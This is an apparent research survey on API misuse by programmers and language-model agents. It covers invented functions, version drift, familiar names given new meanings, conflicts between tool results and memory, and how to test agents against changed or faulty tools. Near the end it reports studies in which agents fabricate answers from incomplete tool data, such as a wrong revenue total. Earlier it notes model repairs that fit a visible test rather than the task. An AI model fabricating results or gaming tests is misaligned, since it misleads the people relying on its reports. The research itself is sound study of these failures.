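The main mistake that language models add to those programmers make is calling functions that don't exist. Tufano and colleagues found 47 of their cases in conversations and 15 in commits, so developers apparently catch most of these mistakes before they commit the code. This is to be expected, because calling a nonexistent function usually produces an explicit error.

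The same filter may explain part of the difference between programmers and models. A programmer who guesses a function's name wrongly sees an error from the compiler or editor and corrects it within seconds, so the mistake never reaches the bug reports that researchers read. Zhuo and colleagues inspected the models' unfiltered answers. Programmers probably invent more names than the catalogues of their mistakes record, though few would give an invented function a complete set of plausible arguments.

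An error message does not always lead a model to a correct fix. In one conversation, ChatGPT called the method `getElement` on a type that did not have it. After the developer reported the error, the model proposed several more fixes that failed, then returned to a version with the original problem. An agent that can look up a type's methods should escape such a loop more easily, but only if it looks them up instead of guessing again.

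Models also invent values. Copilot once correctly updated a program from version 3.5.1 of the OpenSSL library to 3.5.2 but made up the new checksum, a string used to verify the downloaded file. The program would have downloaded the correct file, then failed with an explicit error because the checksum didn't match. An invented account number in a call to `transfer` would also be a well-formed string, but if it happened to belong to someone, the payment would succeed.

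An invented parameter can also fail without raising an error. If a function or tool ignores unknown fields, as the JavaScript function `userinfo` did with its old option name, the agent will proceed as if it had set an option that does not exist.

All of this evidence concerns written code. An agent making structured tool calls doesn't write conditions, loops or exception handlers, but makes decisions between calls instead. If it pays without checking the balance, that is equivalent to a missing condition, and if it continues after an error message, that is equivalent to missing exception handling. The classes of mistakes programmers make are still a useful list of things to test, but the counts don't measure how often a tool-calling agent makes them.

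### Writing code for a stated version

None of the model studies so far isolates mistakes caused by API changes. Zhuo and colleagues excluded outdated calls because a code fragment does not show which library version its author had installed.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested this case directly with 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries. Each prompt states the library version to use, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version installed. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, within the period that most of the models' training data covers, so the models had probably seen the right usage along with the usage for other versions.

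One of the problems asks for the logarithm of the normal distribution's cumulative probability under version 1.9 of the machine-learning library PyTorch. Misra and colleagues explain that PyTorch added a function for this, `log_ndtr`, only in version 1.11. A model that ignores the version number calls a function that is real but not yet available. The correct solution uses another library, SciPy. In the installed version, calling a function that was added later fails just as calling an invented function or one the maintainers have removed would.

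The best score on a single attempt was 51.2%, by OpenAI's o1, and several other large models scored between 48% and 50%. Other ways of working raised the scores:

| Way of working | Best result |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.2% |
| Agent with web search and a place to run code | 55.3% |
| Coding assistant | 55.5% |
| Relevant documentation added to the prompt | 59.4% |
| Second attempt after seeing a failed test | 70.4% |

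The large gain from a failed test should be interpreted with some caution, because some of the repairs evidently fitted the test the model had seen rather than the whole task. Misra and colleagues showed the models the error from one visible test before they tried again, then scored them on hidden tests. Scores rose more on the visible test than on the hidden ones.

Models did best on problems where a function's behaviour had changed, solving 55% to 65% at the first attempt and 60% to 80% after seeing an error. They did worst on problems where a version had introduced a new feature, solving 25% to 50% at first and 50% to 65% after an error. The most common kind of change in the set was to a function's arguments or attributes. In one such problem, GPT-4o-mini used the argument `bw` in a seaborn plot, although the required version had replaced it with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

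Behavioural changes were the easiest for the models, although they are the hardest for a caller to notice. The evaluation removes most of what makes these changes dangerous, because the prompt gives the version and describes the desired result, and the tests check that result. When the name and arguments stay the same, even a model that remembers only one version will write a call that runs. After change B, an agent may have no version number, no notice and no test that checks whether the right amount of money moves.

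A low score also does not prove that a model confused versions, since the model may have failed for an ordinary reason such as a faulty calculation. Misra and colleagues did not test programmers on the same problems, so nobody knows whether people would do better. Across models, scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, but only 0.13 with scores on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming puzzles. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise together exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated.) A high score on programming puzzles is therefore a poor reason to trust an agent with an old or recently changed library.

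The published results cover models from 2025 and earlier, so the 51.2% figure does not describe the models available at the end of 2026. According to *LibEvoBench* (2026), hand-written benchmarks like this one can cover only a few hundred isolated changes.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) reports tests of 16 models on three versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. The models' scores for keeping to the requested version ranged from 0.02 to 0.85. That range is too wide for an average to be much use, so anyone choosing a model for such work needs to test that model.

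In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) studied imports, the lines that tell Python where to find the parts of a library. They had models, including Mistral and DeepSeek, write 100 programs that used fast-changing libraries for building AI applications, and found at least one faulty import in 84 of the programs. Of the 228 faults, 93 gave the wrong location for a real element, 79 were missing imports and 28 named something that did not exist. The rest were deprecated or unused imports.

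In this sample, a real element in the wrong place was more than three times as common as an invented one. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote a program with the library LangChain and imported a PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders`, but the maintainers had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. Majdoub and colleagues chose libraries that change unusually often, so the 84% is not an estimate for stable ones. Still, when an agent calls something that the installed library lacks, the result suggests checking whether it exists in another version or another place before treating it as an invention.

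### Do programmers and models copy common usage?

Many of these mistakes may occur because programmers and models both tend to write the usual call. Programmers learn from examples, and models learn to predict how existing code continues. If so, both should do well where the usual call is correct and badly where it is wrong, out of date or unsuitable for the case.

Amann and colleagues cite a study in which Android developers preferred informal sources such as Stack Overflow to the official documentation, even though the informal sources promoted many insecure API uses. Tufano and colleagues report the clearest case of a language model misusing an API. ChatGPT wrote `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key, whose usual code is 20, but in the program's Python library 20 stands for the letter T. Tufano and colleagues suggest that models mix the conventions of libraries with similar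 functions.

The security tests support the same conclusion. Every valid program that Llama-3.3-70B wrote for six of the tasks, including symmetric encryption and certificate checking, contained a misuse, but none of its valid programs for digital signatures did. Random mistakes would be spread more evenly, so the model seems to have learned one pattern for each task, and some of those patterns were bad.

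Zhuo and colleagues found that their three models often failed on the same methods. All three gave a non-matching answer for 721 of the Java methods and 278 of the Python ones. The models may have copied common usage from similar training code, but they would also fail together wherever the original programmer had made an unusual choice that nobody could have guessed.

Invented functions fit only a looser version of the explanation, in which models copy naming patterns. A function that does not exist cannot itself be common. In the conversation about `getElement`, ChatGPT later tried `getAnElement`, which did not exist for that type either. Both look like ordinary names for a method that returns an element.

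Some results suggest that frequency does not explain everything. In the tests by Misra and colleagues, a version's year of release made no significant difference for most models and settings, although the amount of public code must vary between versions. Models had the most trouble with the middle of the three Qiskit versions. If the amount of existing code were decisive, the newest version should have been the hardest. Models may confuse a middle version with both the one before and the one after it, but this is a guess.

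Calling the right function also does not guarantee a correct solution. In the main comparison by Misra and colleagues, GPT-4.5 called the functions in the reference solutions more often than any other model, in 52.8% of the problems, but solved only 40.8%. Several models that called these functions less often solved more problems.

Missing checks may also have a cause unrelated to copying. A request usually describes the normal case, and both programmers and models write code for that case. Such omissions would persist even if all existing code were perfect.

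Models can apply API definitions that are new to them as well as reproduce what they have seen. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests models on unfamiliar APIs, found that further training helps a model use such an API mainly when the prompt also contains information about it. The practical question is when a model will follow a new definition rather than the usage it learned earlier.

None of these studies measured how often each usage occurs in the training data, which a proper test of the explanation would require. The explanation would be less plausible if the errors stayed the same while the correct usage became more common in that data, or if models made just as many mistakes with libraries that resemble nothing in it, where no familiar usage could mislead them.

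If this explanation is even partly correct, a model will tend to favor the old usage after an API changes. Many misuse detectors assume that the most frequent usage is correct, an assumption Amann and colleagues call naive. Immediately after change B, nearly all existing code still passes dollars, so the most frequent usage is wrong. It stays wrong until most callers have changed and new models have learned from their code. Until then, an agent has to follow the current definition against its prior, and the hardest case is a familiar name with a new meaning.

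## Familiar names with new meanings

A redefinition gives a familiar name a meaning other than its usual one. Change B is a visible redefinition if the provider also rewrites the description of `transfer` to give the unit of `amount` as cents. The caller can then see the correct unit but can still make a mistake by relying on its prior. Programmers make this mistake too, and several experiments since 2023 have measured how often language models make it.

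### What programmers carry over

Psychologists call it interference when old knowledge disrupts the recall of something newer. Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020), in *Here We Go Again*, looked for this effect in programmers who knew one language and were learning another. They drew 30 Stack Overflow posts for each of 15 pairs of languages, keeping only posts in which the programmer connected the two. They checked each programmer's assumption against the accepted answer and found it wrong in 276 of the 450 posts, or 61%.

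In one post, an R programmer wanted to change some values in a table using the Python library pandas, and had translated a working line of R almost symbol by symbol. In Python, the first part of that line returned a copy of the data, so the assignment didn't work as it would have in R.

As Shrestha and colleagues point out, the 61% doesn't mean that programmers' assumptions are wrong 61% of the time. People whose assumptions are correct have little reason to post a question. The share also varied a lot between language pairs, with a correct assumption in only 6 of 30 posts about Kotlin and Java but 16 of 30 about Java and C#. The languages in each pair look similar, so resemblance alone doesn't predict how often programmers make wrong assumptions.

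Experienced programmers have this problem too. Shrestha and colleagues interviewed 16 professionals who had programmed for 5 to 31 years and had recently switched languages. Most had taught themselves the new language, often by looking for equivalents of features they already knew, and this led to errors.

Names can mislead programmers even in a language they know well. Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from widely used libraries without running the code. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while the others saw single letters at first and received the original names in two stages.

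For three of the methods, the original names helped a lot. Developers who had them needed 2.5 to 8 minutes to explain a method that reverses part of a list, while those who started with single letters instead needed 7 to 19. The original names made two other methods harder to understand. The variable names in `replaceChars`, which exchanges individual characters, led two of four developers to conclude that it replaces one piece of text with another. In a method that shortens text, an integer had a name that suggested a string. One developer gave up on that method after 21 minutes, and another gave a wrong answer. Everyone who had started with single letters explained both methods correctly.

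The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because the groups were so small. Still, the developers who started with letters weren't misled when they later saw the same misleading names, presumably because they had already worked out something from the code itself. Avidan and Feitelson remark that a first intuition about a method is hard to change. An agent reading the definition of a familiar-looking tool can't start without such an intuition, because it already has expectations about the tool.

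The results for language models are less clear-cut. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the output of Python code after changing only the names in it. The new names were either neutral placeholders, such as `var1`, or misleading, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers on 37 test items from ordinary classes and 96 solutions to programming puzzles.

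| Model | Classes: original | Neutral | Misleading | Puzzles: original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 82.9 | 75.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 83.7 | 99.3 | 94.5 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 65.3 | 75.5 |

Scores were lower with misleading names than with neutral ones in four of the eight comparisons and higher in the other four. With only 37 class items, a gap of two or three points is about one item.

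A second test by Le and colleagues suggests why familiar names influence models so strongly. They gave the same programs new inputs and counted how often a model still gave the old output, which it had probably memorised. GPT-4o did this for 13 puzzle solutions when they kept their original names, but for only two when the names were misleading. Familiar names apparently help a model recall an answer, whether or not it still applies.

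### Exchanging `len` and `print`

In those tests, a misleading name was only a label, and the Python language kept its usual meaning. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, changed the meaning of Python's own functions. Python allows a program to do this in one line:

```python
len, print = print, len

def show_size(items):
    "Display how many items there are"
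    len(print(items))    # correct after the exchange
```

Normally `len` returns a length and `print` displays a value. The first line swaps the two names, so the usual body, `print(len(items))`, is wrong.

The researchers built their test in four steps:

1. They collected 559 code repositories from GitHub and picked 1,000 functions at random, each of which had a description and used at least two built-in functions.
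2. For each function, they chose two of those built-ins and added a line at the top that exchanged their names.
3. They prepared two bodies for the function. One was the original, now wrong, and the other had the two names exchanged to match the first line.
4. They calculated which body each model considered more likely.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of a whole body is a product:

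P(body | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the function's body, and the prompt contains the exchange and the function's name and description. A model that accounted for the exchange would give the matching body the higher probability.

Every model scored in this way ranked the wrong body above the correct one every time. In Meta's OPT family and OpenAI's text-based GPT-3 families, larger models tended to do so by a wider margin. Salesforce's CodeGen models, trained on code, performed about the same regardless of size. OpenAI's Codex improved with size, but there were only two models to compare.

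The chat models of the time didn't report probabilities, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both programs and asked which was correct. Anthropic's two models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases and OpenAI's two in under 4%. Random choice would have scored 50%, so the models favored the familiar version.

These results are dated, since all the models are from early 2023 or before. The original functions also came from public repositories, so the exact wrong body may have been in some models' training data. That would have raised its probability regardless of how well those models could account for the exchange.

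### A small language with its rules supplied

A better test needs programs whose answers a model can't recall, and it needs to distinguish failures caused by a new meaning conflicting with an old one from failures caused by unfamiliar notation. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, built a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench that separates these two causes. It uses a small language that resembles C, and the prompt supplies the language's complete rules. The model must predict the final value of every variable in a program without running it.

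The rules are formal. The one for addition is roughly:

⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃, where v₃ is the sum of v₁ and v₂

Here σ is the program's current state, meaning the values of its variables. The benchmark has three versions of the rules:

| Version | How a program writes 10 plus 3 | What `10 + 3` means |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | `10 + 3` | 13 |
| Swapped operators | `10 - 3` | 7 |
| Unfamiliar symbols | 10, a letter from an ancient Caucasian script, 3 | The rules don't use `+` |

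The swapped version also exchanges multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", and "and" with "or". In both altered versions, the model has to follow rules it has never seen, but only the swapped operators contradict what it learned in training. The gap between the two scores therefore measures the effect of that conflict.

Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation. Most scored close to 100% at matching rules, including the altered ones, with their English descriptions. The researchers then tested 11 models on 162 programs adapted from human-written code, with a median length of 19 lines. The next table gives the percentage of correct predictions for six of the models.

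| Model | Standard | Swapped | Unfamiliar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step | 65 | 3 | 27 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 | 74 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 2 |

QwQ followed a set of new rules correctly in 86% of programs when the rules used unfamiliar symbols, but in only 7% when the same kind of rule gave `+` a new meaning. GPT-5-mini was almost perfect with unfamiliar symbols, but its accuracy fell by about a fifth when familiar ones were given new meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy barely fell, so not all language models have this weakness.

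For models that don't reason by default, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised scores under standard rules by up to about 50 points, but scores with swapped operators stayed at 2% to 8%. A model that carefully works through every line using the ordinary meaning of `+` will reach the wrong answer more reliably than one that guesses.

The way the rules were written also affected the scores. Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with a second formal notation, which describes the same language in larger steps. QwQ's score with swapped operators rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A provider therefore can't assume that a definition one model follows will work for another.

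Longer programs reduced all the scores. The next table shows the two strongest models' percentages for standard, swapped and unfamiliar rules, in that order.

| Programs | Median length | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by hand | 19 lines | 100 / 79 / 99 | 99 / 98 / 100 |
| Translated by a model | 106 lines | 95 / 65 / 90 | 94 / 87 / 93 |
| Generated at random | 794 lines | 55 / 17 / 23 | 69 / 39 / 47 |

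On the longest programs, even Gemini lost 30 points with swapped operators and 22 with unfamiliar symbols. Most of the loss therefore came from applying new rules throughout a long program, and the conflict between the operators' familiar and new meanings added eight points. With the second notation, that conflict added 23 points.

In their summary, Thimmaiah and colleagues report that accuracies of up to 90% fell by as much as 40 to 60 points under altered rules and harder programs. That summary combines the effects of conflict, novelty and length, and it leaves out large differences between models. On short programs, accuracy fell by 92 points for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B and by one point for Gemini.

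### A follow-up with a partly opposite result

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used the same language for a simpler task. The model only had to decide whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. The researchers made five faulty versions of each of 491 valid programs. One version divided by zero, for example, and another used the keyword `break`, which leaves a loop, outside any loop.

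On the short programs, the median fall was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with unfamiliar symbols. Giving familiar symbols conflicting meanings is therefore not always worse than introducing new ones.

The task probably explains much of this. Swapping operators leaves keywords such as `break` and `continue` unchanged, so a model can still recognize a misplaced `break`, but the unfamiliar symbols replaced those keywords too. Marinov and colleagues found that unfamiliar symbols most impaired the detection of faults involving these two keywords, while swapped operators made division by zero harder to detect. Swaps did more harm than unfamiliar symbols in two of the three strongest models, and many of the weaker models struggled with any new notation. A provider who replaces a misleading name with a meaningless one may therefore make the task harder for a small model.

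### When the name and the code disagree

In the benchmarks so far, the supplied rules were always right. In ordinary software, a name or comment may describe one thing while the code does another, with nothing in the text to show which is correct. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied such conflicts using 45 sets of three short Python functions. In the first function of each set, the name, comment and code agreed. In the second, the researchers changed a word, for example from "even" to "odd". In the third, they changed the code but not the words, as happens when a provider makes change B and keeps the old description.

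In the test, four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) predicted each function's output without running it. Their accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when the words and code disagreed. CodeLlama's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 44.4% when the words had changed, and to 42.2% when the code had changed. Many of the wrong answers were exactly what the misleading words implied.

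The average is probably too high for code in general, because each conflict had to mislead at least one of the four models to be included. Much larger models may also do better.

Abdelsalam and colleagues then examined the models' internal computations with a method called activation patching. As a model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token at each of its layers. The researchers ran a model on two versions of a function and saved the activations. They ran one version again, replaced a single activation with the one saved from the other version, and checked whether the model's output shifted towards the other version's answer. If it did, that activation carried some of the information that determined the answer.

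Replacing the activation at the changed word or piece of code had the strongest effect early, around layer 2 of about 30. Around layers 10 and 11, usually one later token, and sometimes a few, carried the information. By the last layers, it had reached the position where the model writes its answer. The method shows where the difference between the versions traveled through the model, but it doesn't explain why the model so often followed the misleading words.

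This is more useful to researchers than to someone running an agent, because activation patching requires access to a model's internal numbers, which providers of closed models don't normally offer. It might eventually lead to monitors that detect such a conflict before the model acts on it.

### When a tool's answer contradicts memory

An agent can also meet a conflict after a call, when the result differs from its prior knowledge. The evidence on these conflicts shows the opposite, at least for small models, which mostly accept the tool's result.

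Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, collected 542 factual questions with known answers. Each model first answered from memory and then saw the question again with a tool result that the researchers had made right or wrong. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, behaved as follows:

| Situation | What the models did | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
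| Memory wrong, tool right | Followed the tool | 86.0–93.1% |
| Memory right, tool wrong | Kept the right answer | 6.5–17.1% |
| Both wrong | Repeated the tool's answer | 78.4–86.0% |

Further training could make a model rely less on its tools, but often even when the tools were correct. After training on examples of good answers, Mistral-7B kept its correct memory in 53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%, but followed a correct tool in only 57.9%, down from 86.0%.

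Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, measured how often such conflicts arise. They asked seven models the same questions twice, once with instructions to use only memory and once with instructions to use only tools. The two answers differed for 14.1% of questions with GPT-4o and 83.2% with a small Llama model. (The paper's text gives an average of 49.8%, but the mean of its seven listed rates is about 39.9%.)

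When GPT-4o's answer from memory differed from its answer with a tool, the tool-based answer was more often right. For the small Llama model, only the answer from memory was right on 38.1% of all questions, and only the tool-based answer was right on 1.2%. The small model had probably used its tools badly, so an apparently wrong tool result can be the agent's own mistake.

Models can accept a tool's answer that contradicts their memory, yet ignore a rule that changes the meaning of `+`. One likely reason is that a model can copy an answer straight into its reply, but has to apply a new definition at every use and may fall back on the old meaning each time. If so, an agent should more readily accept a tool's reply that reads "paid 2.50 dollars" than apply a definition that gives the unit as cents. None of these experiments compared the two cases directly, and they used different models.

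### Running the code instead of predicting it

One can object that all this is artificial. No provider swaps addition and subtraction, and an agent that can run a program and read the result doesn't need to predict it.

The objection has some merit. After `len` and `print` are exchanged, the wrong body `print(len(items))` raises an error when called, because `len` now returns `None`, which has no length. An agent would see the message and could correct the line. The models tested by Misra and colleagues did much better once they had seen a failed test. In PLSemanticsBench, the newest models did far better than the older ones, and even the newest date from 2025 or before. A model also has much less to adjust to when a developer changes one unit than when most operators in a language have new meanings.

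Redefinitions do occur in real software, though. Thimmaiah and colleagues point out that Python, C++ and several other languages let a programmer give `+` a new meaning for a new kind of object. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that popular libraries redefine built-in functions.

Running the code helps only if the agent can also recognise a wrong result. If a program swapped `min` and `max` instead of `len` and `print`, code written with their usual meanings would run and return a plausible number. To notice the error, the agent would have to compare that number with the correct one, but it may work out what to expect from the same mistaken assumption.

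Abdelsalam and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked their four models to write tests for functions whose words and code disagreed. In 18% to 42% of the checks, the expected result matched the misleading words. An agent that ran one of these checks would at least see it fail, but might then "repair" correct code. Up to 15% of the checks used inputs that gave the same result under either reading, so they passed without showing which reading was right. The models were small and wrote the tests without running them, so a current agent may do better.

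Running code that calls a payment tool moves money, and a reply of "success" wouldn't reveal change B. Unless the provider offers a test account or states the amount in its reply, the agent has to work out the correct meaning from the definition.

### A new name or a warning

A provider who changes what `amount` means can keep the name and add a warning, or choose a new name such as `amount_cents`. The evidence mostly favours the new name. In PLSemanticsBench, every model in the first table of results did better with symbols it had never seen than with familiar symbols whose meanings had changed. In Avidan and Feitelson's study, misleading names led developers to make mistakes that those who began with single-letter names avoided.

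The new name should also have a meaning of its own. The weaker models in the follow-up study might not have coped with a parameter named after an ancient Caucasian letter. The name `amount_cents` shows the unit in every call, and the caller's prior about the word "cents" now makes a correct call more likely.

If the provider makes `amount_cents` required, as `sum` is in change A, an old program that sends `amount` gets an error instead of paying a hundredth of the bill. Renaming `transfer` to `queue_transfer` in change C would likewise make old calls fail, and the new name suggests that something remains to be done.

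After a rename, every existing caller has to change, and a model may go on using the old name for a while. A provider with thousands of callers may therefore decide to keep `amount`.

The case for relying on a warning is weaker. *It's Like Python But* (2018) introduced Transfer Tutor, a training tool that shows programmers code in a familiar language beside code in a new one and warns them about misconceptions they may carry over. This suits people, who can remember the lesson, but warnings and hints have worked poorly on models so far. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried hinting at the right answer over several rounds of conversation with GPT-4, and it still couldn't give the correct code. Cheng and colleagues tried several methods, including a prompt that warned models about possible misinformation, and none effectively resolved conflicts between tools and memory. A clear sentence may well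 be enough for strong recent models, as Gemini's 98% suggests, but a provider rarely knows which model will use the definition.

If the name has to stay, the warning should probably include a worked example, such as "250 pays 2.50 dollars; before the change it paid 250 dollars". This gives the model an example to copy as well as a rule to apply. The tool's reply should state the amount in dollars for the same reason.

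Someone who runs an agent usually can't rename a provider's parameters, but can put a small function in front of the tool and let the agent see only that:

```python
def transfer_dollars(account, amount_dollars):
    return transfer(account, round(amount_dollars * 100))
```

The agent can then keep using dollars, and ordinary code converts the amounts the same way every time. Someone has to update the function whenever the provider's tool changes. If the provider goes back to dollars, an outdated function will pay 100 times the amount of every bill and report success.

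## Testing an agent against changed and faulty tools

Someone who runs an agent can test how it handles a changed API before the provider changes it, by putting a layer of software between the agent and its tools, simulating the change there, and comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the change. Researchers published several tests of this kind in 2026. Most simulate faults such as timeouts and wrong values, and one simulates the updates that real servers go through.

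### How to run the test

For change B to `transfer`, the test could go like this:

1. Choose tasks that the agent usually completes, such as paying an invoice for 250 dollars, and connect it to a simulated bank account.
2. Change one thing in the layer. Here, a call with 250 moves 2.50 dollars and still returns "success".
3. Run the same tasks with the unchanged tool during the same period, as a control.
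4. Repeat each task several times with both versions.
5. Record separately whether the agent noticed a problem, whether it changed its plan and whether it recovered, which here means that the supplier ended up with exactly 250 dollars.

Testers need new control runs because an agent that passed a task once may fail it the next time, even if its tools haven't changed. Without new controls, a tester would wrongly attribute that failure to the change being tested. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which tests a monitor that advises agents about silent tool failures, mixes runs with and without the monitor in random order, so an unrelated event, such as a model update, is unlikely to affect only one group.

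The three results in step 5 call for different remedies. An agent that never notices the problem needs a check on what its tools return, while one that notices but can't continue may need another tool.

Everything except the change being tested should stay the same between runs. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a program that records every tool response during a normal run, then replays the recording with one response changed. The tester can then apply a fix and repeat exactly the same fault. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the program sends it to the real tool. For a payment tool, these calls should go to a test account, because they could otherwise make real payments.

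Small tests detect only large effects. If each group has n independent runs and both succeed with a probability of about p, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is roughly:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

At a success rate of 0.6, the measured difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points with 20 runs per group, and about 10 with 200. Repeated runs of a few tasks provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks, because the results depend on the peculiarities of those few tasks. Detecting rare failures also takes many runs. After 30 payments without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

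Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, also reports how often an agent succeeds in every one of several runs:

passᵏ = P(all k runs succeed)

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds at 90% of payments completes ten in a row only 35% of the time. In Gupta's travel-booking tasks, one agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but succeeded in both of two runs on only 75% of the tasks.

### Explicit errors and wrong values

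In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured noticing, replanning and recovery separately. Kraishan gave six models 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that includes simulated file systems, travel bookings and share trading. The models were an ordinary and a reasoning version of each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

Each model attempted every task twice under five conditions, one without a fault and four with a single fault. The Claude models repeated all their trials with an extra instruction, which brought the total to 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

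Three of the faults were explicit failures. The agent received a timeout error, a message that a tool was unavailable, or a message rejecting a parameter name, as in change A. The fourth was silent, because the call succeeded but the reply contained a wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a run without a fault | Extra steps |
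|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

For the first column, another language model read the tool's result and the agent's next words, without being told whether there was a fault. Kraishan also judged 92 of the trials by hand and agreed with the model on 85.9% of them. An agent that noticed something but didn't write about it counted as not noticing.

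Across the three explicit faults, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. The 58.8% for wrong values may look fairly good beside that, until one considers the 26.8% of trials in which agents reported a problem although the call had succeeded. Subtracting this baseline gives:

- explicit error: 91.3 − 26.8 = 64.5 points
- wrong value: 58.8 − 26.8 = 32.0 points

Measured this way, a wrong value had half the effect of an error message. Another measure counts only the trials in which the agent would not have complained without the fault. Assuming agents would have complained in the same 26.8% of trials anyway, a wrong value prompted a reaction in about 44% of the remaining trials (32.0 of 73.2 percentage points), and an explicit error did so in 88%.

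Recovery rates also need a baseline, because an agent's runs can differ even without a fault. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered only if every field of the final state matched that model's own run without a fault. Two runs without a fault matched in only 63.3% of cases, ranging from 84.4% for the ordinary Claude model to 41.7% for three of the others. The 59.6% recovery rate after timeouts was within the normal variation between runs, as were the rates for renamed parameters and wrong values. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, by 23.4 points.

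Kraishan altered only the value the agent read and left the simulated environment as a correct call would have left it. An agent that believed the wrong value might therefore give the user a false report and still reach the right end state. Under change B, the first call already moves the wrong amount, so the 60.4% for wrong values does not mean that change B would do little harm. A test of change B has to check the balance.

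It isn't clear how much noticing a problem helps agents recover. They recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. But this comparison mixes different faults, including wrong values, which are the hardest to notice and do little harm to the end state. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed the problem, but the link weakened when Kraishan also allowed for differences between models.

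Reasoning models were no safer than the ordinary versions from the same families. They noticed faults less often (by 9.3 points) and changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), while recovery was about the same. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen3. Three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule.

After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, usually with different arguments. Repeated calls are harmful after change C, so a test of `transfer` should include that change.

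Kraishan compares these results with research on people who supervise automated systems, which also distinguishes failing to notice a malfunction from failing to respond to it. Operators sometimes accept wrong output from a machine because nothing in its presentation suggests a fault. The agents' behaviour looks similar, but Kraishan points out that the cause may be different.

### False answers built on incomplete data

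An agent that misses a fault can still do harm through what it reports. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault into the tools. They graded the final answers from 2,100 runs as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication, meaning the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

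| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate for this kind of fault, because in 84 of the 307 runs with the fault, the reply contained nothing that the test could shorten or distort.

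Kaynar and colleagues then varied only the tool's reply, keeping the tool and the timing of the fault the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. The content of the reply therefore affects how often agents fabricate answers, whatever the task.

In 91% of the runs with incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. It took the first reply as valid and continued. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in only 7.0% of runs.

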